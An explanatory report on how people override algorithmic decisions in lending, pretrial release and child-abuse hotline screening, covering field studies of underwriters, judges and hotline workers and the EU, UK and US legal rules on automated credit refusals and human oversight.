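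The lender bought its loans from car dealers. A dealer sent a customer's application to several lenders, each lender bid, and the dealer chose among the offers. A human underwriter used the lender's written guidelines to place the applicant in a risk tier, then set a rate to match. The "machine" was an equation applied to the same kinds of facts, not an advanced AI system. Jansen and colleagues explain in their appendix that the lender estimated the equation by regression, a standard statistical method.

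| | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit, as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that defaulted | about 23.5% | about 21.9% |
| Interest rate, compared with human loans | – | 0.44 points higher |

The study's headline figures, 10.2% more profit and 6.8% fewer defaults, are these gaps as a percentage of the human result. Many of the loans were still running, so part of the profit is an estimate. The gap was about the same, at 2.5 points, on the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

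People and the equation did equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the equation did better on difficult ones, where one might expect human judgement to be most useful. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the equation's profit advantage at 4.1 percentage points for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points for the quarter with the highest.

Incentives explain some of this, because the underwriters earned commission and so gained by winning bids. If a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender restricted the loan. Underwriters made unusually many loans just under that limit, to riskier people and at lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

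The lender assigned applications at random, but dealers decided which bids became loans, and only about 7% did. The underwriters bid lower rates, so they probably won different customers, which may explain some of the gap in defaults. This hardly matters to the lender, since bidding is part of the job, but it makes the trial weaker evidence on how well people judge a given borrower. The higher profit also came partly from charging borrowers more.

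### Why the two experiments disagree

The car lender's underwriters worked without the equation's estimate, so that trial shows what happens when software replaces people. The suppliers' trial shows what happens when people who already have a good model's score get more freedom to depart from it. A person who is less accurate than a model can still improve on its decisions if she changes only those where she has information the model lacks.

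The suppliers often had their own information about customers, because they sold to them, saw their orders change from week to week, and talked to them. In one note in their files, a customer promised to pay eventually, because the supplier had given it 45 days from the start. A car loan underwriter never met the borrower. She had the application, the credit record and the lender's guidelines. Sometimes the dealer also vouched for the buyer, but the dealer wanted to sell the car and so had a reason to mislead her.

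The two studies agree more about incentives than their headlines suggest. The suppliers' judgement made credit risk worse when they were competing for a customer, and the underwriters' loans did worst where it was easiest to make a generous bid within the rules. The suppliers' advantage disappeared when a customer had a Facebook or LinkedIn page, perhaps because the model already had the same information. Such private information can lose its value as software collects more data.

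### Later evidence on overrides

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in China whose loan officers use both a model's recommendation and what they learn from meeting the applicant. From 2021, software made all of the company's lending decisions. When regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the model rejected so many of them that the business stopped growing. In mid-2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, rate and term. An officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who brought in the application.

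The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved in 2024. The researchers estimated that the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the money lent. The officers added to profit on 52% of loans and reduced it on the rest. The company had hired them to find more loans worth making, so a small average loss may have been acceptable.

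The quality of decisions varied widely around the average, and Chen and colleagues looked for what distinguished the good ones from the bad. Officers did better when their notes recorded things the model couldn't easily measure, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with complicated applications, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner.

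Complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation than conflicts of interest, which explained more than private information. In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it rated its officers. After that, private information became more useful and most of the conflicts did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. The study was not an experiment. It also covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

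*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu described the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the reasons didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on. They refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

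By contrast, explanations did not measurably help the online merchant's fraud analysts. The settings differ in too many ways to say why, but when a stated reason doesn't fit the case, the reviewer at least has something specific to check. In another experiment, at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators did best with both explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower. This combination also reduced gender bias.

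### Race and income

If underwriters treat minority applicants worse than the software does, more automation would narrow the gap in refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, tested this with confidential records of US mortgage applications, including the recommendations of automated systems that don't consider race.

The automated systems were already less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. In a 2021 draft, Bhutta and colleagues also note that lenders often set stricter standards than the automated system. After accounting for the system's recommendation and the risks they could see, the researchers found that lenders still refused minority applicants one to two percentage points more often. The researchers also found signs that risks missing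 from their data explained at least some of this gap.

On this evidence, biased underwriters account for only a small part of the difference in refusals, and replacing them with software would leave most of it. That doesn't make the difference fair, since credit scores and savings reflect earlier inequalities. The study also covers only people who applied, so it leaves out anyone a lender discouraged from applying.

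There is less evidence about income. In the car-loan trial, the machine's advantage in profit rose from 1.3 percentage points among borrowers with the least debt relative to income to 3.6 points among those with the most. This result concerns the lender's profit and doesn't show whether poorer applicants got more loans or better ones.

### When European law treats a refusal as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

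A lender may still decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the employee's review must be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate.

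In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA had no decision to explain, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

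The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. So Article 22 still applies to the score if the lender's underwriter nearly always follows it.

The ruling gives lenders a reason to record their overrides. A bank whose underwriters often lend to people with poor scores can argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the scores. The Chinese company would have a good case, because its officers overruled the AI on most of the loans they made. The argument would be weak for a bank that follows the score 99 times in 100, even if the score is excellent and its underwriters are right to follow it.

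In February 2025 the Court held that a customer scored in this way was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving her the formula would not be enough. The agency could, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against hers.

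That kind of explanation would help in the case of the mother's car payment. An applicant who learns that $600 less in monthly debt would have changed the lender's decision knows which line of her credit report to check.

Under a newer EU law on consumer credit, from 20 November 2026 consumers will be able to ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The assessment doesn't have to be "solely" automated, so a bank that uses a score for part of it will have to provide both if asked, even if its underwriters consider every case carefully.

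### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. This part of the Act therefore does not cover the payment filters described earlier, even though they too can block people's access to their money.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

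Neither article requires a person to review each application. Under the AI Act, a lender could let the system refuse people automatically and have a trained team monitor the results, but the lender would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act also gives applicants a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

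### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The government can add detail by regulation.

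A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse people automatically, unless it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond, and have a person review the decision afterwards if she asks.

US federal law doesn't require a person to review a loan application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the application, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. These must be the reasons that actually led to the refusal, such as high card balances or a short credit history. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

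If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. In effect, American law leaves the applicant to check the record after a refusal, while an underwriter who reads a referred file can check it beforehand.

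### A reviewer who confirms every refusal

Suppose a bank's software refuses 600 personal loan applications a day. For each refusal, an employee sees the applicant's name and score, and clicks to confirm after about five seconds. This takes her about 50 minutes a day, and in a year she has never overturned a refusal.

| Law | Does her click count as human involvement? | What the bank owes the applicant |
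| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Almost certainly not | A valid exception, an explanation, and in most cases a real review if she asks |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | The Act has no test for single decisions, but she is probably not adequate oversight | An explanation of the system's role |
| UK, 2025 Act | Probably not | Information, a chance to respond, and a real review if she asks |
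| US, federal credit law | It makes no difference | Specific and accurate reasons |

The employee would fail the regulators' test under the GDPR because she can't see the applicant's income, debts or credit history, so she can't consider the relevant data. She would fail even if she spent ten minutes on each screen. Her five-second reviews don't decide the question on their own, since someone can properly confirm in five seconds that an applicant is 16 years old. Nor does a year without an override, since the model may be accurate. If the bank had counted on her clicks to keep the refusals outside Article 22, and so had no exception to rely on, all 600 refusals a day would be unlawful.

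She would probably fail the British test for the same reasons, but the consequences would be milder. The bank could remove her from the process and refuse people automatically, as long as it offered the safeguards. It would then need someone else, with access to the full file and the power to grant the loan, to handle requests for review.

Under the AI Act, a bank could break the law by assigning oversight to someone who lacks the training, information or authority to do it, even if the software's maker met every requirement of Article 14, with a clear screen and an override button. The bank could fix this without reviewing every refusal, for instance by having a qualified team study a sample each week.

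In the United States, a bank could stop using an underwriter without taking on any further obligations to applicants. This might even lower its legal risk, because an underwriter can give the wrong reason for a refusal. If the software marked an applicant down for high card balances, but the underwriter wrote "irregular income" in the refusal notice because it sounded plausible, the notice would break the rules even though a person wrote it.

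## Pretrial release: judges who can depart from a risk score

After an arrest, an American judge, often with a risk score to consult, decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. Judges often disagree with the software, unlike the bank employee who confirms every refusal. In one large city, they went against its recommendation in 18% of cases. Researchers have used such disagreements to test whether overrides improve decisions. They have found that a few judges do better than the algorithm and many do worse, though some apparent errors may come from judges pursuing aims the researchers didn't measure.

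A judge decides every case, so the court doesn't have to choose which cases to review, but jail places and hearing time are limited. In that city a hearing generally lasts less than five minutes. A court with 200 free jail places has to choose which 200 people to detain, much as the bank with 20 analysts had to choose which alerts to read.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

One prominent tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), comes from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offence while on release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any charge already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years,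 older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The factors do not include race or gender.

Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. Under the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the pending charge adds three points to his total for the risk of a new arrest, and the conviction and the missed date add one each. That gives him five points before his age is counted. The tool converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. It scores the risk of missing court on a similar scale, with different weights, and shows the risk of violence only as a flag, which appears at four points out of seven.

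Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand or merge the three results into one, and it requires the report to the judge to show the result for each factor. The judge can therefore see that three of the man's five points come from the pending charge. If she learns that the prosecutor is about to drop that charge, she has a good reason to discount the score.

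Each court system writes its own grid for turning scores into recommendations. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with the lowest score for missing court is at risk level 1, and one with the highest is at level 5. A violence flag raises the level by one. Another city could attach different conditions to the same scores, so the recommendation combines a prediction with a local decision about how much risk to accept.

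### Why the judge keeps the decision

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* explains that the US Constitution requires release to be the norm and detention "the carefully limited exception". Any conditions a judge sets for release must be no more restrictive than necessary. Due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes away someone's liberty, also favours a hearing before a person who can listen to objections. A defendant can explain to a judge, but not to a points table, that he missed court because he was in hospital.

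The judge may also learn facts that the tool leaves out, such as a place in a drug treatment programme, but how much she learns in court varies. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied the city with the five-minute hearings, where judges usually decided beforehand. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge typically asked him nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Any extra facts came mainly from a written report, which described the charges and might say that the defendant was homeless or that a court officer considered him a threat to others.

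A judge may also care about things other than risk. Even a short stay in jail can cause a defendant to lose his job or home. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. A judge might be reluctant to jail a teenager or a single parent, although the law doesn't always let her act on that reluctance.

### What counts as a better decision

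A court can try to reduce missed court dates, detentions or racial gaps, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, 500 from each of two racial groups, and a tool that sorts them into three risk bands. If everyone were released, 40% of the high band, 20% of the middle band and 10% of the low band would miss court. Group A has 150 people in the high band, 150 in the middle and 200 in the low, while Group B has 50, 150 and 300. The groups may differ because police have watched Group A more closely.

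| Rule | People jailed | Share of group A jailed | Share of group B jailed | Released people who miss court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jail everyone in the high band | 200 | 30% | 10% | 110 |
| Jail half of the high band, chosen by lot | 100 | 15% | 5% | 150 |
| Jail 100 from each group, highest risk first | 200 | 20% | 20% | 120 |

The first rule leads to the fewest missed court dates, the second to the fewest detentions and the third to the smallest racial gap. Under the third rule, 50 people from group B in the middle band go to jail while 50 people from group A in the high band are released, which an American court could hardly do openly.

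Even when people agree on the aim, an accurate score is not enough to show that a tool helps. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, separates three questions: whether the scores predict what happens, whether the tool outperforms judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well but still do worse than judges, and one that outperforms judges may not improve their decisions.

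### New York's judges against an algorithm

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants in New York City would miss court. In non-felony cases, that risk was the only legal ground for the judge's decision, according to a federal digest of the study, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

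The researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, which is that nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. They got around it partly by relying on the largely random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and lenient judges released many people whom strict ones would have jailed. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released and asked what would have happened if the court had also jailed those the model ranked as riskiest. By following this ranking, stricter judges could have prevented as much misconduct with only 48% as many extra detentions.

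They also estimated what would happen if the model ranked every defendant. With the same number of people in jail, misconduct would fall by 14.4% in the worst case, where everyone the judges had jailed would have offended if released, and by 24.7% if jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Alternatively, the court could keep misconduct at the same level and jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people.

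Kleinberg and colleagues report that the model could also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while lowering misconduct. This is consistent with the example in the table, because aims conflict only when a court already uses its jail places about as well as its information allows. If judges often jail low-risk people and release high-risk ones, a court can improve on several measures at once.

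No New York judge used the model, so the study can't show what judges would have done with the model's advice. Its results also depend on the assumption that judges were trying to prevent missed court dates, which was the model's purpose.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data to examine whether the advice improved the judge's decisions.

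The judge could either require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go home, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. These percentages are calculated from counts for 1,891 first arrests in a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
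| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, she agreed with it somewhat more often, but she required cash bail about as often as before.

The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it, and a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved. They could count the second kind directly but not the first, because of the selective labels problem. Randomisation still let them compare the first kind between the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would behave if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the scores and 620 with them, then *N* − 600 people get needless cash bail without the scores and *N* − 620 with them. Whatever *N* is, the judge imposes needless cash bail on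 20 fewer people with the scores.

The trial found no significant improvement, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also calculated limits on how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. Following Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, would also have led to more needless cash bail.

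This verdict depends partly on how bad one considers each mistake. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge over the PSA if a needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that failed. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. Below those thresholds the evidence favoured neither, and it did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The comparison is a fair test of the county's recommendations but a weaker test of the scores behind them. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, but only about 5% were arrested for a new violent offence. If violence is the only outcome that counts, most of those recommendations had to be wrong, however well the tool ranked people. The gap would probably have shrunk if the county had changed its cut-off so that the tool recommended bail only as often as the judge required it.

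The data were also interim and covered around 40% of the trial's cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results mainly as an illustration of their method. They also looked for cases in which the advice would help, and the best rule they found was to show the judge the recommendation only when both main scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would have avoided about one mistake per 100 cases compared with never showing the recommendation.

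### Which judges' overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang avoided the problem of different cut-offs by holding the release rate fixed. A judge can override a recommendation because she wants to release more people or because she thinks the risk score is wrong for this defendant. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared the people she released with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

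Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and their risk of being arrested again. It recommended detaining those who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of them anyway, and jailed 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

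Judges had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers again had to estimate what these people would have done if released. Within each shift, chance largely decided which judge heard each case. For each range of scores, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers only had to extend the trend a little for those scores. A method that assumed less about the people whom even the most lenient judge had jailed gave similar results.

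The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again, by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release by lottery, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

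Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the city released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. The rate would fall, but the number of cases would rise because more people would be released. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. If the city released all 100, about 15 would. The city would free 17 more people and have one or two more cases of misconduct, a trade many people would accept.

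The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides. Years of experience didn't predict skill either, but judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information outside the score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to an officer's warning about a specific danger. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. They also used money bail more, which makes release depend on whether the defendant can pay. The stronger judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, they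 said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

This resembles the evidence from lending, where loan officers did better when they recorded things the model couldn't easily measure. It also suggests letting only the stronger judges override the tool, but they would be difficult to identify. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases did predict performance in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to sort them reliably. It may be more realistic to train judges, for example to consider what a defendant can afford before they set bail.

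The city stopped using the tool in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews it relied on. The 2023 working paper describes the suspension as temporary, and the stated reason was unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

### A recommendation can protect the judge

In a policy brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Angelova and colleagues cite Stevenson's research on Kentucky, among other work, as evidence that judges often override such tools.

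Later work on Kentucky shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when the judge already has the score. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges saw risk scores without recommendations. The state then added recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023) in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Albright used this change as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found that, in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common.

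Judges learned little about the defendant from the recommendation that the score hadn't already shown, but Albright suggests that it made a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him. Some of the blame for the judge's mistake may then fall on the machine, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a machine's failure.

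A risk score could be useful if fear of blame makes judges too strict. Judges in Virginia told researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. But the same fear can make a judge follow advice to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often produced little benefit that the study could detect.

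### Mercy or mistake

Sentencing shows more clearly than bail how an override can serve an aim other than prediction. A bail judge mainly considers what the defendant might do before trial, but a sentencing judge also considers how much the defendant is to blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies Virginia, where courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison.

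The scores did affect sentences. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Those who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all the people with that recommendation avoided jail or prison. The state incarcerated as many nonviolent offenders as before, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

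How judges treated young people explains much of the result. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. But courts have long been more lenient with young people because they regard them as less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

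The judges made many mistakes if reoffending is the only measure. They also often used their discretion as intended, if one believes a 19-year-old deserves a second chance, and outcome data can't be used to settle which view is right. Some departures were harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Adopting the tool widened racial disparities in the courts where it had the most influence.

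Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at the bail stage too. If so, the New York study overstated the judges' errors, because it counted some deliberate leniency as bad prediction. The same objection could apply to the finding that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool.

To test this objection, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The results were also similar within groups of defendants defined by age, race, education and seriousness of charge. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk, so they didn't seem to be neglecting racial fairness.

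The economist Ashesh Rambachan approached the objection differently, by testing whether a judge's decisions fit some consistent weighing of the harms. He analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, and at least 32% of judges failed the test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*. A judge who puts a high value on freedom can pass if she applies that value consistently.

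Together these checks make it hard to attribute all the poor overrides at bail to unmeasured aims. They can't rule out every such aim, since a judge might release a defendant because his mother is dying, and no dataset would record that. But in the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again. A judge who released the man for his mother's sake might have predicted his behaviour accurately and still have gone beyond what the law allows.

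## Child-abuse hotlines: workers who corrected faulty scores

Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they overrode, but workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. The county gave them risk scores in 2016, and a software fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. Researchers have since run randomised trials in other counties to test whether such scores make children safer.

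### From a call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. State law requires an investigation when a report about a child there alleges abuse as the law defines it. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family or close the call.

Before August 2016, the worker relied on her own judgement. She could search a county database with hundreds of items on a family, such as arrests and earlier reports, but the county gave her little guidance on how to use them and couldn't check whether she had looked. She also rarely learned what happened to the child, so she had little chance to improve, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

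The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these records into one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool as first deployed, with two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. It showed the worker the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

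Suppose a report names two children. One has a placement score of 12 and a re-referral score of 19, and the other has 9 and 14. The worker would see 19, the highest of the four scores. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Here the highest placement score is 12, so the worker could close the call without approval despite the 19.

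### A fixed number of investigations

Workers sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the agency adopted the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the rate held steady because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. The tool could therefore change which families investigators visited but could do little to change how many.

The researchers compared calls from January 2015 to July 2016 with calls from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. Among calls with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. If the total number of investigations is fixed, investigating more of these calls means investigating fewer of the others. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 calls scored that high, workers would investigate 26 more of them, and the rate for the other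 800 would fall from about 42% to 38.5%.

Investigations also led to help more often after the tool was introduced. Investigators opened a new case for 21% of the families they visited, up from 18%, and linked 23% to an already open case, up from 19%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the increases are consistent with better choices about which families to investigate.

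### What workers did with wrong scores

The scores were wrong because some of the queries that fetched a family's records during the call wrongly returned zero. For example, if a mother had three earlier reports against her and the query found none, the tool might show a score of 12 instead of 18 and leave off the label that requires a supervisor's approval. The fault could also push a score up, since a zero can raise some estimates and lower others.

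De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared it with what workers saw and did.

| Calls | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| All calls shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15, risk understated | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15, all others | around 30% |

The 66% figure includes the wrongly labelled calls, so the gap between 66% and 57% understates how well workers distinguished correctly labelled mandatory calls from wrongly labelled ones. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, workers would have investigated 69% of the correctly labelled calls.

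Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls showing a score of 13, they were about twice as likely to send an investigator if the true score was higher. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. When the score shown was too high, they were clearly less likely to investigate only if it was in the top band.

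The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators didn't see the score, so they weren't just repeating it.

The hotline workers handled every call, whereas payment analysts see only alerts. The workers could therefore catch scores that were too low, which are more dangerous than scores that are too high.

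### Why they managed it

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main explanations. The workers still had the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy of them was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records and reach a decision without a score.

The screen showed no reasons for the score, and it's unclear whether reasons would have helped. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" might have noticed the fault, or she might have trusted the summary and not opened the records at all. The workers seem to have corrected individual decisions without discovering that the software was broken.

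Workers who ignored the score and read only the records would have produced much the same pattern. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the tool did influence decisions. But the study gives stronger evidence that workers didn't copy the score than that they recognised when it was wrong.

The test was also fairly easy. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and workers could spot an error by looking up the family in the county's records. If those records had been wrong, workers would have had only the caller's account to check them against.

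The corrected score is only what the model would have predicted from the right data, and the model can be wrong about a family even when the data are perfect. A worker who departed from a faulty score and agreed with the corrected one was closer to a better estimate, but that estimate may still have been wrong for that child. The findings on services help to judge whether it was right, though they exist only for investigated families, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

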